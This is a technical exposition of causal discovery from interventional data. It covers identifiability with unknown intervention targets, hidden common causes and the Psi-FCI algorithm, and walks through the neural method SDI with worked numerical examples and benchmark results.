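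The method of Perry and colleagues compares every pair of datasets, so it needs no special baseline. For each candidate graph, it counts the mechanisms that differ in each pair and adds up the counts. In the table, A → B has counts of one, one and two, totaling four. B → A has a count of two for each pair, totaling six. Under faithfulness, the true graph never has a higher total than any other candidate. Their formula for the number of datasets does not apply to a stacked series because it assumes the datasets arise independently.

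Pooling the three states would waste this information. If the learner put all the samples in one table and labelled each row with its state, the label would have arrows to both A and B, as though a single intervention had hit both. Perry and colleagues tested pooling and pairwise comparison in simulations with six variables and error-free tests, changing half of the mechanisms in each dataset. With enough datasets, pairwise comparison recovered the whole graph, while pooling recovered only the Markov equivalence class.

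Hard interventions make stacking more harmful. If a hard intervention stays in force, the arrows into its target stay hidden in all later samples. Once every variable is under a hard intervention, new samples contain no information about any arrow.

### Systems that cannot be reset

In some systems, the effects of an intervention continue after it ends. Such a system has hysteresis, which means that its present state depends on its history. For example, a piece of iron can stay magnetised after someone takes the magnet away. A learner can check for hysteresis by comparing samples from before an intervention with samples from after its supposed end. If the two sets differ, the system has not returned to its baseline, and pooling them would mix two different states.

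A gene edit is also usually permanent, but a biologist doesn't have to reverse it before the next experiment, because they can edit other cells from the same unedited culture. Each edit then starts from the baseline, so the edits don't stack. An engineer can do the same with a simulation by restarting it from a saved state.

Fresh copies are a good substitute for retraction only if their mechanisms are the same. If the edited cells grew in a different week or at a slightly different temperature from the unedited ones, several mechanisms may differ for reasons unrelated to the edit, and the comparison would no longer be sparse. Unedited cells from the same batch as the edited ones are a safer baseline.

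The number of copies can also be a problem. With its typical settings, SDI applies 100 interventions in each of 500 to 2,000 rounds, or 50,000 to 200,000 in total. A simulator can easily supply that many, but a laboratory could not prepare a new culture for each intervention and would have to reuse stored data from fewer edits.

### Partly transparent boxes

Ke and colleagues also consider two kinds of "gray" box, where the learner can see part of what is inside. In one, the learner knows that certain arrows are present or absent. This is common in biology, where earlier experiments have established some of the influences between proteins but not others.

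A known arrow can determine the direction of other edges. In the chain A → B → C, knowing the first arrow determines the second, as it did when an intervention on A revealed the first. In a graph of five variables with an arrow between every pair, one known arrow reduces the 120 equivalent graphs to 60.

Ke and colleagues tested this variant on two standard benchmark networks, Alarm and Barley. On Alarm, which has 37 variables and 46 arrows, SDI had to fill in 40 arrows and recovered 37, with an SHD of 3. On Barley, which has 48 variables and 84 arrows, it had to fill in 50 and recovered 45, with an SHD of 5. The largest graphs SDI had to learn from scratch in the same paper had 13 variables, so prior knowledge made much larger systems manageable. The strongest competing methods could not handle networks of this size, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to SDI rather than the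 easier task.

In the other kind of gray box, the learner can see which variable each intervention targets, so the guarantees for known targets apply. When the target is hidden, SDI guesses it. Ke and colleagues report that SDI guessed correctly 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight, compared with 33% and 12.5% for random guessing. On graphs of seven variables, SDI learned almost as well with its own guesses as with the true targets.

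A leak may also reveal only some of an intervention's targets, as when a gene edit has off-target effects. The algorithm of Gamella and colleagues lets the user enter the known targets and searches for any others.

Treating an incomplete list of targets as complete can produce a false arrow. Suppose A causes B, and an edit meant for B also hits A, quadrupling both noise variances. The distribution of A shifts, so a learner that assumes B was the only target and relies on shifts alone will conclude that B causes A. A learner that also checks the distribution of A given B can avoid this error. If B caused A and was the only target, that distribution would have stayed the same, but its variance has risen from 1/2 to 2. Neither direction fits, so the learner can infer that the list of targets is incomplete.

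## Can the graph be recovered when the learner does not know what was changed?

A learner that does not know an intervention's targets has to infer both the targets and the graph from the same samples. Mascaro and Castelletti credit the first approach to this problem to Eaton and Murphy, who published an algorithm in 2007 but did not address identifiability. He and Geng warned in 2016 that interventions with unknown targets "might be useless" for identifying the graph.

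Their example is a pair of variables, A and B, under a hard intervention. If A and B are dependent while someone randomises A, then A must cause B. But if the learner knows only that someone randomised one of the two, the dependence is explained equally well by A → B with A randomised and by B → A with B randomised.

This example uses only samples drawn during the intervention. A learner that also has samples from before the intervention can check what changed, and three papers from 2020 show how much this helps. The learner loses nothing by not knowing the targets if the system has no hidden common causes, but if there are any, it may be unable to determine the direction of an arrow that it could have determined with known targets.

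### Finding the targets without the graph

A variable that is not a target keeps its mechanism, so its distribution given its parents is the same before and during the intervention. The learner doesn't know which variables are the parents, but it can try every set of other variables. If it finds a set S given which X has the same distribution before and during the intervention, it crosses X off the list of possible targets. X stays on the list only if

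P′(X | S) ≠ P(X | S) for every set S of other variables, including the empty set.

Squires and colleagues define the estimated targets in this way. Without hidden common causes, the list never includes a variable that is not a target, because the learner tries that variable's parents as one of the sets. The list could still miss a target if, by coincidence, some set made the target's distribution look unchanged. Direct I-faithfulness, where I stands for the targets of all the interventions, assumes that no such set exists for any target. The estimated targets then match the true ones exactly.

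In the chain A → B → C, A has variance 1 and each later variable adds noise of variance 1. Someone raises the variance of B's noise to 4 without telling the learner. The distribution of A does not change, so the learner crosses off A. The distribution of C given B does not change, so it crosses off C. The learner tries conditioning B on each of the four subsets of {A, C} and finds a change each time.

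| Conditioning set | B before | B during |
|---|---|---|
| None | N(0, 2) | N(0, 5) |
| A | N(A, 1) | N(A, 4) |
| C | N(2C/3, 2/3) | N(5C/6, 5/6) |
| A and C | N(A/2 + C/2, 1/2) | N(A/5 + 4C/5, 4/5) |

B is therefore the only target, so the learner can apply Yang and colleagues' theorem for known targets. A known intervention on B distinguishes the chain from the fork and the reversed chain, so one intervention with an unknown target is enough to identify both arrows.

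The earlier result about targeting every variable once also holds here. A learner with observational samples and one dataset from a single-target intervention on each variable can identify the whole graph, even if the interventional datasets are shuffled and unlabeled.

Direct I-faithfulness is the part of faithfulness for interventions that concerns the targets themselves. To find the arrows, the learner must also see how each intervention affects variables that are not targets. Squires and colleagues therefore assume full faithfulness for interventions, as in the guarantee for known targets.

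Trying every set is practical only in small systems. With ten variables there are 512 sets for each variable, and with 100 there are about 6 × 10²⁹. Practical algorithms, such as UT-IGSP by Squires and colleagues, instead search for the graph and the targets together. With finite samples, the rule can also miss real targets. A target stays on the list only if the learner detects a change for every set, so when the intervention is weak, one missed change is enough to remove it.

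### When a target looks unchanged

Squires and colleagues use the A–B pair to show that direct I-faithfulness is necessary. Suppose A causes B, and an intervention on B changes the distribution of B given A from N(A, 1) to N(A/2, 1.75). The variance of B is then 1/4 + 1.75 = 2, the same as before.

| Distribution | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| A | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| B given A | N(A, 1) | N(A/2, 1.75) |
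| B | N(0, 2) | N(0, 2) |
| A given B | N(B/2, 0.5) | N(B/4, 0.875) |

Two explanations fit the data perfectly, each with one arrow and one target. Either A causes B and only the mechanism of B has changed, so B is the target, or B causes A and only the mechanism of A has changed, so A is the target. More samples would not help to tell them apart.

The learner can at least notice that something is wrong. Its list of targets is empty because the marginal distributions of A and B have not changed, but their covariance has fallen from 1 to 1/2, which is impossible unless some mechanism changed.

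Knowing the target would settle the question. Suppose the target is B. If B caused A, the distribution of A given B would have stayed the same, but its slope fell from 1/2 to 1/4, so A must cause B. If the target were said to be A instead, the same data would lead to B → A, because under A → B the distribution of B given A would have stayed the same, and it also changed.

Brouillard and colleagues give an example with two binary variables, which we can think of as a switch and an unreliable lamp. The switch is on half the time. The lamp is lit with probability 3/4 when the switch is on and 1/4 when it is off. Reversing the wiring then swaps these probabilities. The lamp is still lit half the time, so the learner cannot tell whether the switch controls the lamp and the intervention changed the lamp's mechanism, or the lamp controls the switch and the intervention changed the switch's mechanism.

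In a linear Gaussian system, such coincidences are as unlikely as other exact cancellations. In the A–B example, the square of the new coefficient and the new noise variance must add up to exactly 2. Such coincidences can still arise by design, for instance if an engineer replaces a component and calibrates the new one so that its output has the same spread as before.

Data processing can also create the problem. Suppose an intervention raises the variance of A from 1 to 4, and an analyst rescales each dataset separately so that every variable has variance 1. A and B now follow N(0, 1) in both datasets, and only their correlation changes, from 0.71 to 0.89. Correlation is symmetric, so the direction is lost. Rescaling all the datasets by the same factors avoids this.

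Direct I-faithfulness can also hold when other parts of faithfulness fail. In the earlier example where A took the values 0, 1 and 2, an intervention on A left B's distribution unchanged. A learner that does not know the target can still identify it, because A's distribution changes whether or not the learner conditions on B. But it can't determine the direction of the arrow, and neither could a learner that knew the target. In the example of Squires and colleagues, by contrast, knowing the target is enough. They show that direct I-faithfulness neither implies nor follows from the assumptions of Yang and colleagues' known-target algorithm.

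### A score with a penalty on targets

Brouillard and colleagues reach the same positive conclusion by scoring each combination of a graph G and a list of targets I:

score(G, I) = fit(G, I) − λ × (number of arrows in G) − λ_R × (number of targets in I)

The fit is the highest average log-likelihood that a model with this graph and these targets can reach, summed over all datasets. In each interventional dataset, the model may give the listed targets new mechanisms, but every other variable must keep its mechanism from the observational dataset.

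Without the penalty on targets, the learner could always explain the data by treating every mechanism as changed. Suppose A causes B in the usual pair and someone raises the variance of A from 1 to 4. The table shows how far some of the possible explanations fall short of a perfect fit.

| Graph | Targets | Shortfall in fit | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A | 0 | λ + λ_R |
| A → B | None | 0.22 | λ |
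| A → B | A and B | 0 | λ + 2λ_R |
| B → A | A | 0.10 | λ + λ_R |
| B → A | B | 0.12 | λ + λ_R |
| B → A | A and B | 0 | λ + 2λ_R |

Three explanations fit perfectly, and one of them has the arrow backwards. The penalty on targets, λ_R, favours the true explanation because it needs only one target. If λ_R were above 0.22, however, the learner would score better by ignoring the intervention and accepting the poorer fit. The penalty on arrows, λ, also has to be small. The true explanation beats all the others, including those with no arrow, if λ is below 1.15 and λ_R is between 0 and 0.22.

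Theorem 2 of Brouillard and colleagues generalises this. If both penalties are positive and small enough, any combination of graph and targets with the highest score has exactly the true targets and a graph in the true interventional equivalence class. The theorem makes the same assumptions as the guarantee for known targets, such as faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true distributions, and these must have finite entropy so that the scores are finite and the learner can compare them. The learner must also know which dataset is observational.

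The proof covers two ways a list of targets can be wrong. If the list omits a true target, the model has to give that variable the same conditional distribution in two datasets. By faithfulness, the real distributions differ whichever parents the candidate graph assigns to the variable, so the fit is worse by some positive amount. If the penalty is small enough, the reduction from listing fewer targets can't make up for this. If the list contains every true target and some extra ones, the extra targets add to the penalty without improving the fit, since the true graph and targets already fit perfectly. Once the targets are correct, the rest of the proof is the same as for known targets.

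How small the penalties must be depends on the true distributions, so a learner can't work it out in advance. Brouillard and colleagues choose the penalty on arrows by checking how well the fitted model predicts held-out samples. Their theorem also concerns the highest possible score, which their neural-network method, DCDI, may not reach.

The penalty cannot help the learner when direct I-faithfulness fails. In the example of Squires and colleagues, each explanation fits perfectly with one arrow and one target, so their scores are equal.

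### Hidden common causes

*Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets* (Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. In its main example, A causes B, a hidden variable L influences both, and the intervention targets A.

For example, let L follow N(0, 1), let A be L plus noise of variance 1, and let B be A + L plus noise of variance 1. An intervention then raises the variance of A's noise to 4.

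| Distribution | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| A | N(0, 2) | N(0, 5) |
| B given A | N(3A/2, 3/2) | N(6A/5, 9/5) |
| B | N(0, 6) | N(0, 9) |
| A given B | N(B/2, 1/2) | N(2B/3, 1) |

All four distributions change, even though the mechanism of B stays the same. The distribution of B given A changes because A carries information about L. When A's noise is larger, a high value of A is weaker evidence that L is high, so it predicts a smaller contribution from L to B.

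The search for targets described above would therefore list both A and B. The graph B → A with both variables as targets and no hidden variable reproduces the whole table, so the learner cannot reject it. If the learner knew that A was the only target, it could reject this graph, because the variance of B rose from 6 to 9 and an intervention on A can change B only if A influences B.

If hidden common causes are possible, either direction of the arrow between A and B can explain the data, even when every intervention has a single target, as Ke and colleagues assume. Suppose a hidden variable U follows N(0, 2), B is 3U/2 plus noise of variance 3/2, and A equals B − U. An intervention on B alone that raises its noise variance to 9/2 produces exactly the same table.

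### Comparing every pair of datasets

To determine which explanations the data can distinguish, Jaber and colleagues treat the graph and the targets as one hypothesis, which specifies which mechanisms differ between any two datasets i and j. They compare every pair of datasets, rather than only comparing each one with the observational dataset. For each pair, they add a vertex Z_ij to the graph, with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms differ.

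A collection of distributions has the psi-Markov property for a hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

- Within each dataset, all the conditional independences implied by the graph hold.
- Between each pair of datasets i and j, P_i(Y | W) = P_j(Y | W) whenever W, together with the other extra vertices, separates Y from Z_ij in the augmented graph.

Two hypotheses are psi-Markov equivalent if exactly the same collections of distributions have the property for both.

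Comparing all pairs of datasets can reveal more than comparing each one with the baseline. Suppose A causes B in the usual pair, without hidden variables, and two experiments each change both mechanisms. Both raise the variance of B's noise to 4, but one raises the variance of A to 4 and the other to 9. Comparing either experiment with the baseline doesn't reveal the direction, because both mechanisms have changed. Only A's mechanism differs between the two experiments, so comparing them with each other can reveal it.

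The two experiments differ only in the mechanism of A. The distribution of B given A is N(A, 4) in both. If B caused A, both mechanisms would have to differ, since B changes from N(0, 8) to N(0, 13) and A given B changes from N(B/2, 2) to N(9B/13, 36/13). The comparison therefore identifies A → B.

Yang and colleagues' theorem does not determine the direction in this case, even if the learner knows the targets, because it does not use the fact that B's mechanism is the same in both experiments.

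Without hidden common causes, two hypotheses are psi-Markov equivalent exactly when their augmented graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures. When there are hidden common causes, Jaber and colleagues reduce each augmented graph to one that contains only the measured variables and the extra vertices. In the reduced graph, an edge joins two vertices if no set of the remaining vertices separates them. For the hypotheses to be equivalent, the two reduced graphs must have the same skeleton, the same v-structures, and the same colliders on certain longer paths.

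In the example with L, the reduced graph for the true hypothesis has an edge from Z to B, although B is not a target. Without conditioning on A, Z and B are connected through Z → A → B. Conditioning on A blocks that path but opens Z → A ← L → B, where A is a collider. For B → A with both variables as targets, the reduced graph also has an edge between every pair of the three vertices. Neither graph therefore has a v-structure, so the hypotheses are equivalent.

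### The Psi-FCI algorithm

Jaber and colleagues turn this theory into an algorithm called Psi-FCI. It extends FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a standard algorithm that learns from observational data and allows for hidden common causes. Psi-FCI takes only the datasets as input, so the user does not have to list the targets or say which dataset is observational.

Each edge in its output has a mark at both ends. On the edge between X and Y, an arrowhead at X means that X does not influence Y, and a tail at X means that it does, directly or indirectly. A circle means that the data do not determine whether the mark should be an arrowhead or a tail.

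1. The algorithm creates an extra vertex for each pair of datasets, so ten datasets give 45 extra vertices. It then joins every vertex to every other with an edge that has a circle at both ends.
2. It removes all the edges between extra vertices.
3. For each pair of measured variables, it searches for a set that makes them independent. If it finds one, it removes the edge and records the set. It can use any of the datasets for this, because soft interventions leave the same independences in all of them.
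4. For each extra vertex Z_ij and measured variable Y, it searches for a set W such that Y has the same distribution given W in datasets i and j. If it finds one, it removes the edge and records the set.
5. Whenever two vertices that are not adjacent share a neighbour, it checks the recorded set that separates them. If the shared neighbour is not in that set, the neighbour is a collider, and both edges get an arrowhead there.
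6. It directs every remaining edge at an extra vertex away from that vertex. Then it applies seven of FCI's orientation rules until they produce no more changes. FCI's other three rules apply only when the way the samples were selected creates dependences, which Jaber and colleagues rule out.

In one example, the true graph is the chain A → B → C and the unknown target is B. The learner has two datasets, so there is one extra vertex, Z. The skeleton steps leave edges between A and B, B and C, and Z and B. The empty set separates Z from A, so B is a collider between them, and both edges get an arrowhead at B. Conditioning on B separates A from C, so B is not a collider between A and C. Because the edge from A already has an arrowhead at B, the edge between B and C must point from B to C.

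Only the mark at A remains a circle. B does not influence A, but A may influence B, or a hidden common cause may influence both. The edge B → C has no such ambiguity. If B and C had a hidden common cause, the distribution of C given B would have changed during the intervention, and the edge between Z and C would have remained.

In the example with L, the algorithm finds no separating set for any edge. It directs the edges from Z towards A and B, but leaves circles at both ends of the edge between A and B. Jaber and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm for known targets, which has an extra rule that directs this edge as A → B. That rule is not valid when the targets are unknown.

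Jaber and colleagues prove that Psi-FCI is sound, meaning every arrowhead and tail in its output is correct. They also prove that it is complete, meaning no method using the same independences and invariances could replace any of the remaining circles, because for every circle, one equivalent hypothesis has a tail in that place and another has an arrowhead. The hardest part of the proof is showing that each of these hypotheses corresponds to a real causal graph and list of targets.

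Both results assume unlimited samples, soft interventions and faithfulness, which here means that only the independences and invariances implied by the true hypothesis hold. In 2020, it was still unknown whether any algorithm was complete for known targets when hidden common causes are possible.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

The theorems differ because of what an edge at an extra vertex Z means. If there are no hidden common causes, Z is adjacent to a variable exactly when that variable is a target. Equivalent hypotheses have the same skeleton, so they also have the same targets. Jaber and colleagues conclude that the equivalence class contains the same number of graphs whether or not the learner knows the targets, in agreement with Squires and colleagues and with Brouillard and colleagues.

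If hidden common causes are possible, Z can also be adjacent to a variable that is not a target, such as B in the example with L. Equivalent hypotheses can then have different targets, which may leave the direction of an arrow undetermined. Whether it does depends on the system, since Psi-FCI still identified B → C in the chain.

Experimenters should therefore record the intended targets when a system may have hidden common causes. Even an incomplete record can help if it shows that some variables were not targets. In the example with L, knowing that B was not a target would rule out both alternative explanations.

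### When the learner cannot tell which dataset is observational

If interventions are soft and the learner compares all pairs of datasets, it can infer just as much about the graph without knowing which dataset is observational. For example, in the A–B pair without hidden common causes, the learner can infer the direction from a change in the variance of A alone, whether the intervention raised it from 1 to 4 or lowered it from 4 to 1. Jaber and colleagues prove that Psi-FCI is complete whether or not the learner knows which dataset is observational.

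The learner does lose information about the targets. It can identify which mechanisms differ between two datasets, but not which dataset has the undisturbed version of each. If the mechanisms of both A and B differ, one dataset may be observational and the other from an intervention on both variables, or one may come from an intervention on A and the other from an intervention on B.

The single-target assumption can resolve this ambiguity if there are no hidden common causes and the interventions target at least two different variables. The observational dataset is then the only one that differs from each of the others in just one mechanism, because datasets from interventions on different variables differ from each other in two mechanisms.

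Methods that compare every dataset with a fixed baseline are more vulnerable. If both A and B were changed in the baseline dataset, both mechanisms may appear to differ in every comparison, and the learner can't determine the direction of an arrow between A and B.

Hard interventions are even worse, because they hide the arrows into their targets. UT-IGSP looks for arrows by running independence tests on the observational dataset alone, so it would miss an arrow from A to B if that dataset actually came from an experiment that randomised B.

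## How does the neural method Structure Discovery from Interventions work?

The theorems on unknown targets establish when samples determine the graph, but not how to find it in practice. Thirteen variables allow about 2 × 10³¹ acyclic graphs, far too many to score one at a time. Structure Discovery from Interventions (SDI), which Ke and colleagues designed for the black-box task, instead keeps one number for each possible arrow (156 for 13 variables), representing the degree of belief that the arrow exists. SDI tests randomly drawn graphs on samples from interventions and raises the numbers for arrows that help predict those samples.

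### The two-variable precursor

The method grew out of *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), in which Bengio, Deleu and colleagues studied two variables. They reasoned that a model with the correct causal direction should have less to relearn after an intervention. Suppose A causes B, each variable takes ten values, and an intervention changes the distribution of A. The model A → B only has to relearn P(A), which has 9 free parameters. The model B → A has to relearn both P(B) and P(A | B), which have 99 in total, so it should need more samples.

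To test this, they fitted both models to a large sample from the undisturbed system, changed the distribution of A, and trained both on the new samples in small steps. Across 10,000 runs, the right model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 samples. It later closed because either model can represent any joint distribution of A and B.

The learner's belief in A → B is σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number γ. Let L(A → B) be the likelihood of the new samples under the first model, meaning the product of the probabilities that the model gives them as it adapts. L(B → A) is the same for the second model. After each intervention, the learner adjusts γ by one step of gradient descent to reduce

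−log [σ(γ) × L(A → B) + (1 − σ(γ)) × L(B → A)]

The gradient of this expression is the current belief minus the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the new samples. For example, if the belief in A → B is 1/2 and the samples are twice as likely under A → B, Bayes' rule gives 2/3 and the gradient is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. Gradient descent moves γ against the gradient, so the belief in A → B rises. In the experiments, this belief approached 1 within 500 interventions.

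All of those interventions changed the cause. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) also studied interventions on the effect and found that the hypothesis does not always hold. If an intervention changes the distribution of the cause and both variables take K values, the wrong model's parameters have at least K times as far to move as the right model's, measured by squared distance. But if a hard intervention randomises the effect, the wrong model's parameters may have less far to move. In simulations with 20 values per variable and mechanisms drawn uniformly at random, the wrong model adapted faster after such interventions. The right model still adapted faster on average across interventions on the cause and on the effect.

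SDI keeps the beliefs and the way of updating them, but it does not measure the speed of adaptation. Its networks learn only from undisturbed samples and then predict samples from an intervention without retraining. Ke and colleagues hypothesize that the graph that best predicts the effects of unseen interventions is most likely to be the causal one.

### Phase 1: learning from undisturbed samples

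SDI keeps an M × M table in which σ(γ_ij) is the estimated probability that X_j is a direct cause of X_i. It draws a graph by including each arrow with its estimated probability. Ke and colleagues illustrate this with a fork in which A causes both B and C. Partway through learning, the estimated probabilities are 0.894 for A → B, 0.973 for A → C, and between 0.045 and 0.116 for the four other possible arrows. With these probabilities, about 61% of the graphs that SDI draws are the true fork.

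Each variable has a small neural network that takes the values of the other variables as input and returns a probability for each of the variable's categories. A sampled graph masks the inputs. If the graph has no arrow from C to B, the network for B receives zeros in place of C's value, so it predicts B without using C.

In the first phase of each round, SDI repeatedly draws a graph and a batch of undisturbed samples, and trains the networks to give the samples a high likelihood under that graph. With 13 variables, each variable has 4,096 possible sets of parents. Training a separate model for each set would take too much computation, so each variable has one network that learns to predict it from whichever inputs the mask lets through. SDI most often draws the sets to which it currently assigns high probability, so the networks train on those sets the most.

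These networks alone can't distinguish equivalent graphs, because they learn only from undisturbed samples.

### Phase 2: guessing the target and scoring graphs

In the second phase, someone intervenes on the system, and SDI first has to infer which variable the intervention targeted. It computes the average log-likelihood of each variable on a small set of samples from the intervention and picks the variable whose log-likelihood has fallen most, since the networks should still be able to predict any variable whose mechanism has not changed.

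The A–B pair shows why these guesses improve as SDI's beliefs about the graph improve. SDI handles only discrete variables, but this example uses normal ones because the reasoning is the same and the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose A causes B, and an intervention raises the variance of A from 1 to 4. Under the graph A → B, the average log-likelihood of A falls by 1.5 and that of B does not change, so the guess is A. Under B → A, both fall by 0.75, so the guess is no better than chance. A learner whose beliefs are mostly wrong will therefore often guess the wrong target.

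The rule can also fail when the graph is right. Suppose a sprinkler is on 70% of the time, whatever the season, and someone fixes it to "on". Its average log-likelihood rises from −0.61 to −0.36, because it now always has the value to which the network gave a higher probability. Another variable's log-likelihood may fall even though its mechanism is unchanged, if the intervention moves its parents to values that make it harder to predict. The rule works best when an intervention gives its target values that were previously unusual.

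After guessing the intervention's target, SDI draws several graphs from its beliefs and scores them on samples from the intervention. Each variable's score is its likelihood given its parents in that graph. SDI leaves the guessed target out of the scoring because the target's values came from the intervention rather than from the mechanism the network has learned.

### Why SDI leaves out the target

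Without this omission, SDI could not learn the direction of the arrow in the A–B pair. Adding the arrow A → B changes the log-likelihood of a value b from log P(b) to log P(b | a). Adding B → A changes the log-likelihood of a from log P(a) to log P(a | b). By Bayes' rule,

log P(b | a) − log P(b) = log P(a | b) − log P(a)

so the two arrows gain or lose exactly the same amount on every sample, whatever the intervention did. SDI can prefer one to the other only if it leaves out one of the two variables.

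The table shows the average gain for each arrow when A causes B. In the first two rows, the intervention raises the variance of A from 1 to 4. In the last two, it raises the variance of B's noise from 1 to 4.

| True target | Variable left out | Gain from adding A → B | Gain from adding B → A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +1.10 | Not scored |
| A | B | Not scored | +1.10 |
| B | B | Not scored | −0.40 |
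| B | A | −0.40 | Not scored |

If SDI correctly guesses which variable was intervened on, interventions on A strengthen the true arrow and interventions on B weaken the false one. A wrong guess leads to the opposite conclusion from the same samples. Random guesses would support both arrows equally on average, so they would be no more useful than scoring both variables every time.

Even with known targets, a soft intervention can make this score misleading. Suppose one intervention lowers the variance of A from 1 to 1/4, and another lowers the variance of B's noise from 1 to 1/4. The true arrow A → B gains 0.16 from the first, but the false arrow B → A gains 0.53 from the second, because B now follows A more closely and so predicts it better. These samples still determine the direction, since the distribution of A given B has changed, which would not happen if B were the cause. SDI doesn't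 use this evidence because its score measures how well a graph predicts the samples and doesn't check whether a mechanism has stayed the same.

Hard interventions avoid the problem. Randomising B removes any information it carried about A, so on average the arrow B → A can't improve the prediction of A. Interventions that merely tighten an existing dependence should be rare in Ke and colleagues' simulations, where the target's new mechanism is random. They may be more common in practice, for example when an engineer replaces a worn part with a more precise one.

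### Phase 3: updating the beliefs

In the third phase, SDI turns the scores into a gradient for each belief. Let c_ij(k) be 1 if the k-th drawn graph has an arrow from X_j to X_i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let L_i(k) be the likelihood of X_i under that graph. The gradient for γ_ij is

g_ij = Σ_k (σ(γ_ij) − c_ij(k)) × L_i(k) / Σ_k L_i(k)

which equals the current belief in the arrow minus the share of the total likelihood that belongs to graphs with the arrow.

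For example, suppose the belief in an arrow is 0.5 and SDI draws two graphs. The graph with the arrow gives X_i a likelihood of 0.6, and the graph without it gives 0.3. The gradient is

[(0.5 − 1) × 0.6 + (0.5 − 0) × 0.3] / (0.6 + 0.3) = −0.15 / 0.9 = −1/6

Gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore raises γ_ij from 0 to 1/6 and the belief in the arrow from 0.50 to 0.54. The gradient is the same as in the two-variable example because the likelihoods again differ by a factor of two.

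Ke and colleagues call the weights L_i(k) pseudo log-likelihoods, but the formula works only with likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues, who derived it, define the weights as products of probabilities. If the weights were logarithms, they would be −0.51 and −1.20 in the example, and the gradient would be about +0.20. SDI would then weaken the arrow that improves the prediction. Anyone who programs the method from the 2023 paper alone could easily use logarithms by mistake.

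The formula is also noisy. If both graphs in the example included the arrow, the gradient would be −1/2 whatever their likelihoods, and if neither did, it would be +1/2. At a belief of 0.5, one of these happens half the time, and SDI then changes its belief even though the graphs give no evidence about the arrow. Over all possible draws of two graphs, the gradient averages −1/12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, whereas an unlimited number of graphs would give the exact value of −1/6. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this bias and show that it vanishes as the number of drawn graphs grows.

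Scoring each graph on more samples does not remove the noise. If each of ten samples is twice as likely under one graph as under another, the first graph's likelihood is 1,024 times as high, and it gets almost all the weight. Every arrow into X_i in that graph then gets credit, including any that did nothing to improve the prediction.

*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) reduces the noise by separately averaging the log-likelihoods of graphs with the arrow and graphs without it, then taking the difference. The resulting gradient has about a tenth of the standard deviation, so the method needs fewer graphs.

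### The penalty on two-way arrows

If cycles are allowed, a cyclic graph can predict better than the true graph. Knowing a variable's effects usually helps to predict it, just as seeing wet pavement makes it more likely that it rained. So if an intervention targets some third variable and does not change the joint distribution of A and B, adding A → B improves the prediction of B as much as adding B → A improves the prediction of A.

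In a large system, most interventions are of this kind. Suppose A and B belong to a system of ten variables, and interventions on the other eight do not affect the pair. Each of those interventions gives both arrows a gain of 0.35. If the interventions on A and B are the same two as in the table and the guesses are correct, the average gain per intervention is 0.39 for the true arrow and 0.24 for the false one, so SDI would eventually infer both.

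To prevent this, SDI adds a penalty on pairs of opposite arrows,

J = Σ_{i≠j} cosh(σ(γ_ij) × σ(γ_ji))

where cosh(x) = (e^x + e^(−x))/2. The function is smallest at 0, so the penalty is lowest when at least one of the two beliefs is 0. It also acts more strongly on the weaker belief. If SDI's belief in A → B is 0.9 and its belief in B → A is 0.6, the penalty pushes γ for the second arrow down four times as hard as for the first. A small advantage for the true arrow can therefore grow until the false one disappears.

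Ke and colleagues adapted an earlier penalty on cycles of every length, keeping only the part for two-variable cycles because suppressing longer ones was not worth the extra computation. SDI could therefore produce a graph with a longer cycle, such as A → B → C → A. A second penalty discourages unnecessary arrows, which would otherwise go unpenalised if the network ignored the extra input.

SDI repeats the three phases, and its final graph contains every arrow with a belief above 0.5. Ke and colleagues stopped their experiments after 50,000 training steps, by which time most beliefs had settled close to 0 or 1. They gave the cycle penalty a weight of 0.5 and the sparsity penalty 0.1 throughout, and found that larger graphs were more sensitive to these weights.

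### Results on simulated systems

Ke and colleagues tested SDI on artificial systems with 3 to 13 variables, whose mechanisms were neural networks with random weights. The graphs ranged from chains, which connect all the variables with the fewest possible arrows, to full graphs, which have an arrow between every pair. They also used small networks from the Bayesian Network Repository, a collection of standard test cases, including Asia, an eight-variable model of lung disease, and Sachs, a model of 11 proteins and related molecules in human cells.

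They compared SDI with five other methods. DAG-no-tears and DAG-GNN also learn a graph by gradient descent, but they can use only observational samples. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and its nonlinear version look for sets of parents that predict a variable equally well under different interventions. The fifth method is Eaton and Murphy's early algorithm for interventions with unknown targets. The table gives the structural Hamming distance for five of the test systems, and the SDI values are the worst of five runs.

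| Method | Asia, 8 variables | Sachs, 11 variables | Chain, 13 variables | Collider, 13 variables | Full graph, 13 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-no-tears | 14 | 22 | 39 | 24 | 71 |
| DAG-GNN | 10 | 19 | 14 | 12 | 77 |
| Nonlinear ICP | 8 | 17 | 12 | 7 | 28 |
| ICP | 5 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Eaton and Murphy | 0 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SDI | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

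SDI made no errors on Asia, six on Sachs, and seven on the full graph, which has 78 arrows. It was the best method on every system in the table except Asia, where Eaton and Murphy's algorithm also made no errors. That algorithm adds an extra variable for every real one, and the computation it needs roughly doubles with each variable, so it could not handle more than ten real variables.

Some of the comparisons are less impressive than they look. The two observational methods could not have recovered the chain or the full graph reliably, because 13 graphs are equivalent to the chain and over six billion to the full graph. The collider is a fairer test because all its arrows belong to v-structures, so observational samples determine the whole graph. DAG-GNN still made 12 errors on it, as many as a graph with no arrows would, and DAG-no-tears made 24. Nonlinear ICP did no better than an empty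 graph on the chain either. Ordinary ICP was the strongest competing method that could handle the larger systems, with only two errors on each of the two sparse graphs.

The target guesses were much better than chance, but their accuracy fell as the systems grew.

| Variables | SDI's accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 33% |
| 4 | 93% | 25% |
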